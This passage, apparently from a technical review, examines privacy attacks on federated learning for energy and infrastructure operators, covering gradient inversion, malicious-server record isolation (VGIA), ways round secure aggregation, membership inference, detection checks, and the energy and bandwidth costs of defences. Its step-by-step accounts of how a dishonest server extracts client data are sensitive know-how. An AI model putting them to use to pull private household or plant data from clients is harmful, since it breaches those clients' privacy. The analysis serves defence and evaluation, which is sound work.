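| Random noise | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Pruning | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Signs only | 1.05 | 1.23 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Pruning, which discards part of the gradient, hardly impeded either attack. A small forecasting model gives the server many more equations than it needs, so removing some of them probably leaves enough. Adding noise or sending only the sign of each gradient entry stopped TS-Inverse from recovering the data accurately, but Learning to Invert still recovered it fairly closely. Meijer and colleagues think Learning to Invert did better because it trained on gradients with the same defence applied and could learn to compensate. An operator that tests a defence should therefore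 assume the attacker knows about it.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, compared defences on images using a ResNet-18 with sigmoids, which make reconstruction easier. The table below shows some of their results on the small CIFAR-10 images. The middle column is for an ordinary matching attack, and the last is for CI-Net, which fits an untrained generator to the gradient.

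| Defence | Model accuracy | Similarity, matching attack | Similarity, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% of the gradient | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Light noise | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Heavier noise | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| NODE | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |

CI-Net still recovered most of the image despite pruning, a defence that would have looked excellent if tested only against the matching attack. On chest X-rays, another defence, Soteria, nearly eliminated the leak under three attacks, but CI-Net's reconstructions were as good as with no defence.

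NODE is Ren and Zhang's own method. It adds noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that the update still points partly in the direction that improves the model. The noise is always the same multiple of the gradient's length. This keeps accuracy high, but it has a side effect. If $\alpha$ is the fixed cosine of the angle between the true gradient $g$ and the protected one $g'$, then

$$\lVert g \rVert = \alpha\,\lVert g' \rVert$$

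A server that knows $\alpha$ can therefore calculate the exact length of the true gradient. In a forecasting model, that length grows with the forecasting error, so a sudden increase could show that a household or plant had an unusual day. Ren and Zhang state that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as standard training with noise, given an assumption about gradient lengths. It is difficult to see how that can hold while the length remains exposed, because differential privacy has to hide any difference in length between neighbouring data sets.

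Standard differential privacy stops image reconstruction, often with noise too weak to give a meaningful guarantee. In tests by Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues, the noise that hindered reconstruction corresponded to $\varepsilon$ values of 8, 25 and 50. Even at 8, the formal bound would let an observer go from 50% to more than 99.9% certainty about whether a record was in the training data. A defence can easily prevent reconstruction without preventing membership inference, because reconstruction requires getting thousands of numbers approximately right, while membership inference requires only a single bit.

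Stronger protection can greatly reduce accuracy. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, trained small image classifiers with 20 clients whose data followed different patterns. With $\varepsilon = 4$, a standard method reduced the similarity of reconstructed CIFAR-10 images from 0.64 to 0.27, but also reduced the model's accuracy from 70% to 29%. Two other differentially private methods gave similar protection with accuracies of 51% and 52%.

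In their alternative, HyperFL++, each client keeps the last part of its model private, along with a short list of numbers that describes the client. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns that list into the weights for the rest of the model, and the client sends only the hypernetwork's weights to the server. Attacks reconstructed the data about as poorly as they did under differential privacy, and accuracy was higher than with ordinary FedAvg in most tests.

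Guo, Huang and colleagues argue that the server cannot run the attack without the private parts of the model. This is plausible for existing attacks, but it does not establish a limit on what the shared weights reveal. Their test used an attack developed for ordinary gradients, and researchers have had little time to design one for hypernetworks.

### A smart meter and a substation camera

A smart meter meets most of the conditions under which reconstruction worked. Its records are short, its hardware favours small models, and an attacker can learn from public data what household load looks like. Whether reconstruction succeeds then depends on the batch size. If the meter trains every night on only the newest sample, the server receives the gradient of a single record, which is the easiest case to reconstruct. If it trains on a year of data in batches of 32 and reports after several passes,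 its training is far outside the range that Meijer and colleagues tested.

The utility controls several of these conditions. It can use larger batches, several local steps and a recurrent model, and it can avoid sigmoids in fully connected layers. These choices are easy and worth making, but the case for them is only that attacks under these conditions have failed or that nobody has tried them. Secure aggregation is different because it prevents the server from seeing the individual gradient that all of these attacks start from.

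A substation camera is closer to the conditions under which reconstruction failed, because it would probably run a detector on large images and train on several at a time with active normalisation. The risk rises if developers freeze the normalisation or shrink the images. A low-resolution thermal camera with a small convolutional network would be among the cases that Valadi and colleagues explicitly exclude.

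A fixed camera also gives the attacker an advantage because the background hardly changes, so one old photograph of the site supplies most of every new image. In the experiment that started from a noisy copy of the true image, the attack on resistant models recovered little beyond what the attacker already had. An attacker who starts from an old photograph might likewise recover the empty yard but miss the repair crew, which is the only part worth hiding. However, the experiment did not test whether an attacker could use a gradient to recover a small change against a known background. The labels may matter more than the pixels here. Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker the detector's labels and boxes, and those alone would show that people or vehicles were on the site.

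None of these studies attacked a load-forecasting model that clients had trained the way a utility probably would. Such an experiment would use batches of 32 or more and several local steps, and repeat the attack as the model improved. The attacker's auxiliary data would come from a different region, and a second attacker would get the same data but no gradient, to show how much of the reconstruction was a good guess about typical households. It would score attackers on whether they found absences and peaks, because a low average error on standby load matters little to residents.

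## Experiments with a dishonest server and with inference about records or plants

An aggregation server can become malicious even if the utility trusts the company that runs it, because an intruder who takes it over can send the clients any model. Imperatrice and Romano place the server in the DMZ, which an intruder coming from the business network reaches before the plant. They add that all participants send their updates there, so one break-in can expose every operator in the federation.

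An intruder who alters the model can recover far more data than one who only observes. Guo and colleagues tested an attack in which the server inserts a specially built layer at the front of an image model. The attack recovered 60 or 61 images exactly from batches of 64, even for full-size photographs. However, clients normally know the model's architecture, and common machine-learning software rejects or ignores an unexpected layer, as Wang and Li observe in *Hear No Evil* (2025). Newer attacks therefore tend to change only the weights.

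### Isolating a record with altered weights

In April 2026, Diana and colleagues published an attack of this kind, called VGIA, for tabular data (rows of numbers such as sensor readings). It relies on a property of gradients. If only one record activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that record exactly. A malicious server can create this condition, which occurs only by chance when the server is honest.

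The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights, so they all compute the same score for a record. It gives each neuron a different bias, which sets the threshold the score must exceed to activate that neuron. For example, with shared weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, load records of (0.4, 0.3, 1.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 2.4) kW have scores of 8.8 and 11.1. Both records activate a neuron with a threshold of 8, but only the second activates one with a threshold of 10.

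| Neuron | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 8 | (0.25, 0.2, 0.975, 0.9) | 0.75 |
| Threshold 10 | (0.05, 0.05, 0.075, 0.6) | 0.25 |
| Difference | (0.2, 0.15, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.5 |

Dividing the differences recovers the first record. The subtraction works only if the second record contributes equally to both neurons, so the server sets the later layers to give each neuron a known, constant effect on the output, then corrects for that effect.

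Because the server does not know the scores in advance, it starts with thresholds spread over the whole possible range. It then discards the slices between thresholds that contain no scores and divides the others more finely in the next round. This requires only the highest and lowest possible value of each feature, which the server has if clients scale their readings to between 0 and 1. Once it has a record's inputs, it looks for the target value that would have produced the observed gradient, and with squared error only one value fits.

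### How the attacker can be certain

Tabular records had seemed safer than images partly because an attacker could not tell a correct row from a mixture of several. An earlier attack on tabular data repeated its search 10 to 30 times, relying on the quarter of the values that varied least, but this was slow and still unreliable. Methods such as SPEAR can check their results, but they need the number of records in a batch to be smaller than the number of features in each record. For house sales described by 18 numbers, a batch could contain at most 17 sales.

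VGIA checks its results by comparing successive rounds. Suppose records $a$ and $b$ fall into the same slice, and the server observes the mixture $0.5a + 0.25b$. Before the next round, the server draws new random weights for the last layer. This changes the model's error on each record and so the proportions of the mixture, perhaps to $0.3a + 0.4b$. No multiple of the new mixture equals the old one, so the server can tell that the slice still contains more than one record. If the new thresholds have separated the two records, the server observes a multiple of each and can combine them to reproduce the old mixture.

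Diana and colleagues prove that this test is correct with probability 1 if the records in the slice are linearly independent. Because this condition applies only to the slice, the batch can be far larger than the number of features.

In the main experiments, each client trained a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer and sent one gradient computed on its entire data set. The baseline is CTP, an earlier attack by the same group that keeps splitting slices until they reach a preset width. CTP works best when the attacker knows the smallest gap between any two records' scores, information a real attacker would not have.

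| Data | VGIA | CTP |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2,048 records | All in 11 rounds, certified in round 12 | All in 20 rounds with the ideal width |
| House prices | All within 11 rounds | At most 1,000 correct and about 420 false records when the width was too large |
| Smartphone motion sensors | Not all, because of rounding errors | Not all, for the same reason |
| CIFAR-10 images | All in 12 rounds | More than 12 rounds with the ideal width |

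After four rounds on the census data, CTP had recovered nearly 1,000 records, more than VGIA had by then. But it had also produced about 430 false records, which the attacker could not have distinguished from the real ones. VGIA produced no false records in that experiment.

### Would the attack work on an operator's system?

Computing one gradient on all the data is unusual. Guo and colleagues regard several local steps as normal in practice, as do Wang and Li. Diana and colleagues also tested VGIA under FedAvg, on 1,024 census records. The table shows the share of records recovered after 30 rounds and, in brackets, the share of the attack's results that were false.

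| Local passes | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% (3%) | 78% (6%) | 78% (18%) |
| 2 | 41% (4%) | 63% (8%) | 84% (12%) |
| 5 | 25% (9%) | 39% (14%) | 53% (20%) |

Local training thus reduces the leak and makes the certificate less reliable, but leaking a quarter of a client's records is still serious. The learning rate was only 0.0001, and a higher one would probably blur the slices more.

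An operator should not rely on local steps for protection if the server chooses the settings. The server usually sends the clients a training program along with the model, so an intruder could tell them to take one step on all their data. Clients can prevent this by fixing the number of passes and the batch size in their own software.

The attack also needs the training records to stay the same across rounds. A detector that trains only on the latest week of traffic would keep changing the contents of each slice, which should disrupt both the search and the certificate. A meter that trains on a fixed year of readings would not present this obstacle.

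Narrow models slow the attack because each neuron applies only one threshold per round. With 64 neurons, the server could isolate at most 63 records in a round, so 2,048 records would take more than 30 rounds. The server could still recover all 365 daily records from a meter within a modest number of rounds.

The last assumption is that clients apply whatever model they receive. This is probably realistic unless the client's software runs automatic checks. Operators of control systems are usually cautious about software changes, but they don't have time to review a new model manually every round.

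### Getting around secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the server still chooses the model from which clients compute them. Pasquini and colleagues exploit this, without breaking the cryptography, by sending different models to different clients in the same round. The target receives the normal model, while the other clients receive one whose ReLU neurons never activate, so their gradients are zero whatever data they hold. For example, if utilities A, B and C would normally send 5, 7 and 3, but B and C send zero instead, the sum is 5, which is A's update.

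Under FedAvg, B and C return their weights unchanged, and the server subtracts them from the sum, leaving the target's update. The target is therefore no better protected among a million meters than among three utilities. The server picks a new target each round to read everybody's updates.

B and C can easily notice that their gradients are zero, but A has no sign that anything is wrong. If B and C then refuse to send their masked updates, the server has too few participants to unmask A's update.

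Pasquini and colleagues also developed a much less conspicuous version, which affects only two of the model's parameters. The server trains the target's copy so that these parameters have a non-zero gradient only if a particular record is in the batch. In everyone else's copy, their gradient is always zero, so the sum for these two parameters shows whether the target has the record. On three image datasets, the attack was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128. It never missed a record that was present, but similar images sometimes caused a false alarm. Clients cannot reliably notice the two suppressed entries because zeros are common in the gradients of trained models.

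Clients can defeat both versions by making sure they all train the same model. They can exchange signed hashes of the model they received, which adds a communication step. Alternatively, each pair can avoid this step by deriving its mask from both their shared secret and the received model. If two clients have different models, their masks do not cancel and the server gets a meaningless sum.

Both solutions require keys that the server cannot forge, so a federation of meters would need a certificate authority independent of the server.

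### Detecting an altered model

A server can also send the same malicious model to every client, which clients could not detect by comparing the models they received. In principle, VGIA could then recover the records of all clients as if they were one large batch, though the server would not learn which client each record came from. Diana and colleagues did not test the attack with secure aggregation.

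Clients therefore need to inspect the model. VGIA is easy to detect because it gives all the neurons in the first layer identical weights, which ordinary training would practically never produce. A good check would compare the weights' proportions as well as their exact values, since an attacker could scale each neuron's weights and bias together without moving its threshold.

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) presents checks against four other recent attacks, one of which uses the same pattern of identical weights. A client looks for improbable structures in the weights and for unusual behaviour in its error and gradients. It needs to store only one extra copy of the model, from the last round it took part in. Carletti and colleagues conclude that clients can detect these attacks effectively without changing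 the training protocol. VGIA appeared five months later, so nobody has yet shown that the checks catch it, but they probably do because it shares the pattern of identical weights.

The disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio is not always a dependable check. It divides the length of the largest single-record gradient in a batch by the combined length of the others, and a value above 1 raises an alarm. In a batch of eight, equal gradients give a ratio of 1/7, or 0.14. If one gradient is ten times as long as each of the rest, the ratio is 10/7, or 1.4. Wang and Li found that the ratio stayed close to zero during the attack that inserts a layer, because that attack recovers many records at once instead of amplifying a single one. VGIA would probably escape this check for the same reason.

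The hardest changes to spot are those the server learns by training. In the SEER attack, the server trains the model together with a secret decoder, so the weights look like the product of normal training. SEER can extract an image with a chosen property from a batch of 512. However, Wang and Li report that it becomes much less effective when the model uses something other than batch normalisation, or when clients take several local steps, as in FedAvg.

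Wang and Li conclude that malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems with suitable detection. This seems reasonable for image models. Many of the traces of an attack that they describe arise because the attacker has to get the image through convolutional layers undistorted. A fully connected forecasting model has no such layers, so the attacker has less to alter and leaves less for a client to detect.

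### Testing whether a record was in the training data

An attacker who cannot reconstruct anything may still be able to test a guess. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, developed a membership inference attack for an honest-but-curious server. The server needs a candidate record, such as a sample of malware traffic, and computes the gradient $g$ that the record would produce. For each client $k$, it then measures how closely the direction of the update $u_k$ matches $g$:

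$$M_k = \frac{u_k \cdot g}{\lVert u_k \rVert\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

A client that trained on the record should have a higher value than the others. The server fits a normal distribution to the other clients' values, with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ in round $t$, and calculates how unusual the target's value is. It averages the result over $T$ rounds:

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi\left(\frac{M_{\text{target},t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

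Here $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. If the others average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the target's value is 0.04, that round contributes 0.977. A client without the record would average about 0.5. A second version of the attack uses the model's error on the record instead of the gradient's direction.

The experiments mostly used ten clients and 300 rounds. The table shows the share of training records that each attack identified while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 other records. For FedMIA, it gives the better result of the two versions.

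| Model and images | Model outputs only | Best earlier attack | FedMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 55% | 67% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 44% | 69% |
| AlexNet, skin conditions | 0.3% | 41% | 62% |
| ResNet-18, skin conditions | 0.3% | 32% | 36% |
| Image generator, CIFAR-100 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |

A rate of 67% is high enough to be useful to an attacker. If an attacker tested 1,000 records and ten were in the client's data, the attack would identify about seven of the ten and wrongly flag one other record.

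The membership inference attack became stronger with more local passes, although these make reconstruction harder. An operator that increases local training to guard against gradient inversion may therefore make membership inference easier. More clients also helped the attacker, because the server had more updates to compare.

When the clients' data differed greatly, FedMIA identified more than 98% of training records. Zhu and colleagues caution that the task is easier in that case. If only one client has pictures of a certain kind, an attacker can almost work out the answer from the label alone. The same would be true if only one plant in a federation ran a particular process.

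FedMIA also assumes that no two clients hold the same record, which may be false for utilities that have faced the same malware. To guard against this, it discards any other client whose value is more than three standard deviations above the mean. But with nine other clients, no value can be more than 2.83 standard deviations above their mean, so this filter could not have removed any client in the ten-client experiments. In a small federation, two utilities with the same malware sample would each make it harder to detect that the other holds it.

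Noise, sparser updates and several changes to the training data did not stop the attack when kept weak enough to preserve the model's accuracy. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues) likewise found that defences applied separately by each client are ineffective against strong attacks that track the model through training. Secure aggregation blocks FedMIA, which needs individual updates, but only if the server cannot isolate a client by sending it a different model.

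Other clients can attack too. A member utility receives the shared model in every round and can keep each version, which secure aggregation does not hide. One method that Bai and colleagues tested measures how quickly the model's confidence or error on a record changes between rounds. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), malicious clients also send specially crafted updates to help them infer membership.

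### From a record to facts about a plant or household

Membership inference reveals little about a record the attacker already has, so what matters is whether the attacker can link the record to a particular client. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, discusses this as source inference, which means identifying the participant who owns a training record. An attacker with a supposedly anonymous collection of load curves could use it to match each curve to its meter and then read that household's habits from it.

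There is weaker evidence that a server can infer a property, such as whether a plant's backup pump is out of service. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a server could train its two-parameter detector to respond to any chosen property, but the 99% accuracy is for detecting one specific image. The false alarms from similar images suggest that a detector could recognise a type of record. A server might simulate the plant with one pump switched off and train a detector on the resulting measurements. Whether this would work depends on how closely the simulation matches the real plant.

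None of the malicious-server or membership results above comes from power, water or other infrastructure data. VGIA's closest test used data from smartphone motion sensors, and the membership attacks used images. Imperatrice and Romano plan to run FedMIA on household and wind-farm data but have no results yet.

Membership inference could work better or worse on plant data than in these experiments. Successive windows of plant data overlap, so a window the client used may be almost identical to one it did not, which would increase false alarms. Small forecasting models may also memorise less than the large image models tested here. But plants differ from one another much more than randomly divided image collections do, and such differences made FedMIA more effective.

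### What the finished model reveals

An attacker who can only query the finished model is much less able to identify training records. In the FedMIA experiments with image classifiers, the attack that used only the model's outputs identified 0.2 to 0.4% of training records, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This attack was simple, though, and better ones might identify more.

Facts about a whole group of records may be easier to infer from a finished model. In *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a possible attack on a chip inspection model. An attacker gives the model microscope images of chips from two generations of manufacturing technology. If the model's confidence is much higher for one generation, its training data probably included chips of that generation. Lee and colleagues do not report a success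 rate for this attack.

An intrusion detector has a similar weakness that is hard to avoid. If it confidently recognises a rare attack, at least one member of the federation has probably recorded that attack or one very like it. Anyone with access to the detector can also test attacks on it to find which ones it misses.

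## Measurements of energy, computing time and communication

Every defence uses some of a client's energy, computing time or bandwidth, or reduces accuracy, and many industrial clients have little to spare. Water and gas meters often run for years on one battery. Electricity meters have mains power but small processors, and remote substations may depend on slow radio links that sometimes fail. Operators also keep field equipment for decades, so the clients in one federation can differ greatly in speed.

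### Training on a small device

Duttagupta, Zhao and Shreejith (2024), in *Exploring Lightweight Federated Learning for Distributed Load Forecasting*, trained a forecasting model on an Arduino Uno R4 WiFi, a cheap hobbyist board that stood in for a smart meter. The model was a fully connected network with only 5,569 weights, which predicted the next half-hourly reading from the previous week's 336. The board trained on one day of data and then forecast the following day. According to a USB energy monitor, this added 50 milliwatt-hours (mWh), or 11%, to the board's idle consumption of 440 mWh.

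The paper describes the 50 mWh as an average over the entire day, which leaves it unclear whether the figure is per day or per hour. If the board used 440 mWh in a day of idling, it would draw only 18 mW, which seems too little for a board with a Wi-Fi module. The figures may therefore be hourly, in which case training and forecasting would add 1.2 Wh a day.

Either amount is negligible for a meter on mains power. But a large lithium cell of the kind used in water meters holds roughly 70 Wh, and 50 mWh a day would drain it in less than four years even if the meter did nothing else. At 1.2 Wh a day, it would last two months. A battery-powered meter would have to train much less often or offload training to a gateway, which would then need the meter's raw readings.

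The experiment covered only local training, without a privacy defence. The board sent its forecasts to a laptop over a cable, so the result does not include radio transmission of updates. The paper also calls the processor 8-bit, but this generation of the board has a 32-bit one, so older meters might perform worse.

Larger models need much more capable hardware. In *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids*, 30 Raspberry Pi 4B computers trained a recurrent forecasting model for 100 rounds. Each round took 70 to 100 seconds, so the run lasted two to three hours. Training used 450 MB of memory, while the Arduino board has 32 KB. The paper describes the Raspberry Pi's computing power as comparable to that of smart meters, which seems to overstate what most installed meters can do.

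### The cost of encrypted inference

The highest energy figures are for inference, which means running a trained model on new data. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, compared three ways of protecting inference. They timed the models on real devices, then used those times to simulate a network of four servers and twelve smaller devices. They estimated energy use by assuming that a device's power draw rises linearly with its workload.

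The table gives the estimated energy in watt-hours for one inference on a heartbeat recording. The three models are image classifiers adapted to time series, and AlexNet is the most demanding. The first figure in each range is for a 500 Mbit/s network and the second is for a 250 Mbit/s network.

| Protection | LeNet-5 | SqueezeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 |
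| Two-party computation | 0.009–0.011 | 0.030–0.042 | 0.31–0.48 |
| Three-party computation | 0.016–0.019 | 0.052–0.071 | 0.50–0.74 |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | 1.1 | 13 | 20 |

In two-party and three-party computation, the machines hold secret shares of the input and the model and exchange messages throughout the calculation. A faster network therefore saves energy by reducing the time they spend waiting for messages. Fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, so one server can run the whole computation on encrypted data. The 20 Wh for AlexNet would run one of the simulated servers at full power for eight minutes.

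Differential privacy appears to have almost no overhead because the noise is added during training. The trained model then runs at its normal speed on unencrypted input, which the server can see. The table therefore compares methods that protect different things.

Damie, Pop and Posthuma (2025), in *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, measured energy more directly, using the counters built into an Intel processor. Encrypted inference took about 100 times as much energy as unencrypted inference for linear models and at least 100,000 times as much for neural networks. Trieu and colleagues estimated ratios of about 1,200 for LeNet-5 and 18,000 for AlexNet. Both teams used the same encryption library, so the difference probably comes partly from the unencrypted baseline. Damie and colleagues ran very small models in efficient batches, which makes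 any overhead look larger.

Damie and colleagues also warn against using run time as a measure of energy. Spreading a calculation over four processor cores may cut the time to a quarter while using about the same energy. The simulation by Trieu and colleagues depends heavily on run times, so its absolute values are rough, but no plausible error would explain a difference of several thousandfold.

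None of these ratios applies to ordinary federated training with homomorphic encryption. A client computes its update on its own unencrypted data and encrypts only the result, and the server only adds the encrypted updates. Encrypted inference has to perform every multiplication and activation function in the network on encrypted data. Trieu and colleagues leave federated learning out of their comparison because they study inference.

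The ratios are more relevant to designs that keep the entire training process encrypted, such as the one Yıldırım and colleagues proposed. Damie and colleagues found that training even a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, took at least 100,000 times as much energy with encryption as without it. They tested only one encryption scheme, and others may use less energy.

### Sending an encrypted update

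Emmaka and Tran timed the encryption that federated training needs. Their protocol, Hyb-Agg, combines homomorphic encryption with pairwise masks, and each client sends one message per round. They simulated 50 clients on a Raspberry Pi 4, each with an update of 8,192 values. A client took 432 milliseconds to generate keys and to encrypt and mask its update, and the server took 191 milliseconds to add and decode.

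Trieu and colleagues put the maximum power draw of the newer Raspberry Pi 5 at 10 watts. At that power, 432 milliseconds would use 0.0012 Wh, about as much as one unencrypted inference in their simulation and less than a ten-thousandth of the 20 Wh for encrypted AlexNet.

Message size is a bigger problem. Each client sent 787 KB per round, which Emmaka and Tran describe as a twelvefold expansion over the 65.5 KB needed to store 8,192 numbers at 8 bytes each. Machine-learning models usually store their weights as 4-byte numbers, which would take up only 32.8 KB, so the practical expansion is 24-fold.

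Encryption enlarges small models by an even greater factor because it packs values into fixed-size blocks. With the block size that Hyb-Agg would choose, the 5,569 weights of the Arduino model would also become 787 KB, about 35 times their plain size. The board could not hold the whole message in memory at once.

The next table shows how long one client would need to send 8,192 values. The two link speeds are examples of a modest radio link and a very slow one, and the times exclude retransmissions and other overhead.

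| Form of the update | Size | At 250 kbit/s | At 5 kbit/s | 100 rounds at 5 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 4-byte values | 32.8 KB | 1 second | 52 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| Pairwise masks alone | About 33 KB | 1 second | 52 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| Hyb-Agg | 787 KB | 25 seconds | 21 minutes | 35 hours |

On either link, sending the message takes far longer than encrypting it. A utility with a fibre connection would notice neither delay. A meter's radio might also use more energy than its processor, but none of these experiments measured a radio. Emmaka and Tran ran the server and all the clients on one Raspberry Pi, with no network between them and random numbers as updates.

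The homomorphic encryption in Hyb-Agg has no obvious benefit. The server learns the sum with or without it, and the pairwise masks would hide the individual updates if the clients added them directly to the updates. Masks alone would also need only one message per round and tolerate the same number of colluding clients. Each message would be about as large as the plain update, because a masked number takes up hardly more space than an unmasked one.

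The encryption also does not make the protection last longer. Emmaka and Tran chose encryption settings meant to withstand quantum computers, but the masks still depend on a key exchange that such computers could break. Each client's message has two parts that add up to its update once the mask is removed, so anyone who stored the messages and later broke the key exchange could read every update. Replacing the key exchange after installation could mean updating thousands of devices in the field.

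### Clients that drop out or finish late

In plain federated learning, the server can average whatever updates arrive. Under secure aggregation, a missing client creates extra work because its masks no longer cancel. According to Emmaka and Tran, the classic protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues needs about five message exchanges in each training round, and a client can fail during any of them. If a client has a 98% chance of completing each exchange, it has about a 90% chance of completing all five. In a group of 100, about ten would drop out, and the others would have to help remove the missing clients' masks.

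Slow clients add to the delay at every exchange. If one substation's link takes 30 seconds to deliver a message, five exchanges take at least two and a half minutes, however fast the other links are. The server can keep rounds short by setting a deadline and treating late clients as absent, but this repeatedly excludes the same aging equipment. That would be a poor trade-off for a maintenance model, because most faults presumably occur in aging equipment.

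There is little evidence on what a client loses by missing rounds. Duttagupta and colleagues compared a household that received every model update with a low-consumption household that missed some. Forecasts for the second household were somewhat worse in ten months and more than ten times worse in July and August. The July and August values may be misprints, and because the households differed, the comparison can't separate the effect of missed updates from the effect of household habits.

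One-shot protocols such as Hyb-Agg remove the repeated exchanges, so a client has to be online only long enough to send one message. But the version that Emmaka and Tran tested needs a message from every client. If each client has an independent 98% chance of delivering its message, a round succeeds 90% of the time with five utilities and 36% of the time with 50 clients. With 500 meters as clients, it would almost never succeed. Emmaka and Tran suggest adding secret sharing to recover from absences, which would bring back some of the communication that the one-shot design removed.

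Computing time also grows with the number of clients, because each client makes a mask with every other client. At the rate measured on the Raspberry Pi, each client in a federation of 5,000 meters might need up to 43 seconds of computing per round. Although Emmaka and Tran designed Hyb-Agg for small connected devices, it seems better suited to a few utilities with reliable links.

Asynchronous training lets the server use updates as they arrive, so a slow client no longer holds up the others. However, that client may send an update computed from an outdated model, which can pull the shared model in the wrong direction. Secure aggregation complicates asynchronous training because the server still has to collect a group of updates before it can remove the masks. Emmaka and Tran report that LightSecAgg can do so even when clients upload at different times. The group size is a compromise between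 speed and privacy. Groups of three would fill quickly, but each update would be hidden among only two others, and changing membership would let the server compare sums from different groups.

**Hierarchical designs** divide the clients into groups and combine the results in stages. With 1,000 meters in a single group, nearly 500,000 pairs need a shared mask. Splitting the meters into 50 groups of 20 reduces this to 9,500 pairs. However, whoever combines the groups sees 50 subtotals, so each household is hidden among 20 instead of 1,000. If a local aggregator fails, its whole group drops out of the round.

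Some metering networks are already hierarchical. In *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning*, Rahman, Moriano and colleagues (2025) simulated a network in which meters pass one another's models along a chain to the utility's server. In a chain of ten, the meter nearest the server has to send its own message and nine others. With Hyb-Agg, those ten messages would total 7.9 MB and take more than four minutes to send at 250 kbit/s.

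A relay could in principle add its own message to the ones it receives and forward only the total, since ciphertexts and masks can be added in any order. If the masks extended across the whole federation, the partial total would reveal nothing to the relay, but a single broken link would spoil the round for every participant.

### Compression and fewer rounds

Compression shortens the sending time, but a smaller update does not necessarily reveal less. *FedMPDD* (Rostami and Kia, 2025) tested existing compression methods, such as sending only the largest entries of the gradient, on an image classifier with 319,242 weights. An attacker could still reconstruct images with a similarity of 0.74 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. Similarly, in experiments by Meijer and colleagues, discarding part of the gradient barely slowed attacks on load forecasts. Compression keeps the most informative part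 of the update because training needs it.

Rostami and Kia's own method held the similarity to between 0.14 and 0.22. Each client draws $m$ random directions $u_j$, which are lists of +1s and −1s as long as the gradient $g$. It sends the $m$ products $s_j$ and the random seed that generated the directions, and the server estimates the gradient from them:

$$s_j = u_j \cdot g, \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\,u_j$$

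If the gradient is (3, 1) and the only direction is (1, −1), the client sends their dot product, 2. The server learns that the first entry exceeds the second by 2, which is also true of (5, 3). With 600 directions, training to 60% accuracy took 1.3 GB of uploads, compared with more than 470 GB without compression.

The protection weakens with each round. If a client's gradient stayed the same, the server would receive $m$ new equations per round and could solve for all $d$ entries after about $d/m$ rounds. This would take about 530 rounds for the image classifier with 600 directions, but only ten for a model the size of the one on the Arduino. Real gradients change during training, so this is a worst case.

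More seriously, an attacker who wants the training record may not need the whole gradient. Rostami and Kia's lower bound on the reconstruction error assumes an attacker who compares the estimate $\hat g$ with the full gradient of a guessed record. Since the server has the seed, it could instead multiply the gradient of its guess by the same directions and compare the products. A small colour image has about 3,000 unknown values, so 600 products cannot determine it without further knowledge. A load-forecasting record in the experiments by Meijer and colleagues has at most 192, so 600 products could in principle determine three such records. Good privacy results on images may therefore be weak evidence of privacy for meter data.

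The method is also awkward to combine with secure aggregation. Each client uses its own directions, so the server needs each client's products separately to decode them. If all clients used the same fresh directions in a round, the server could decode the sum, but this would be a different method with its own effects on training.

*EdgeDetect* (Mohammad, 2026) reduces each entry of an intrusion detector's update to a single bit before encryption. The quality of an attacker's reconstruction fell from 31.7 to 15.1 decibels, where each 10-decibel drop means a tenfold increase in squared error. Meijer and colleagues found that sending only signs gave much less protection against an attack trained on such updates, so the *EdgeDetect* result probably depends on the attack.

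EdgeDetect's reported reduction in communication, from 450 MB to 14 MB per round, seems to leave out the encryption. The client encrypts each bit separately with a 2,048-bit key, which would produce a 512-byte ciphertext for each bit, 128 times the size of an uncompressed 4-byte value. The server also holds the decryption key and receives each client's ciphertexts, so it could decrypt them.

Pairwise masks would preserve much more of the saving. Each masked value needs only enough bits to hold the total, and the sum of 50 one-bit values fits into 6 bits. An update of 8,192 values would then take about 6 KB, or ten seconds at 5 kbit/s. Operators on slow links who rely on masks for confidentiality therefore have good reason to compress updates before masking them.

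Reducing the number of rounds also saves bandwidth. In experiments by Duttagupta and colleagues, going from 20 rounds to 5 raised the average forecasting error by nearly 4%, which many utilities might accept to cut traffic to a quarter. Fewer rounds also mean fewer noisy releases under differential privacy and fewer sums for a server to compare, but one unprotected gradient can be enough for reconstruction. Clients that report less often usually train longer between reports, and Zhu, Li and colleagues found that more local passes made membership inference easier.

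### Accuracy when clients differ

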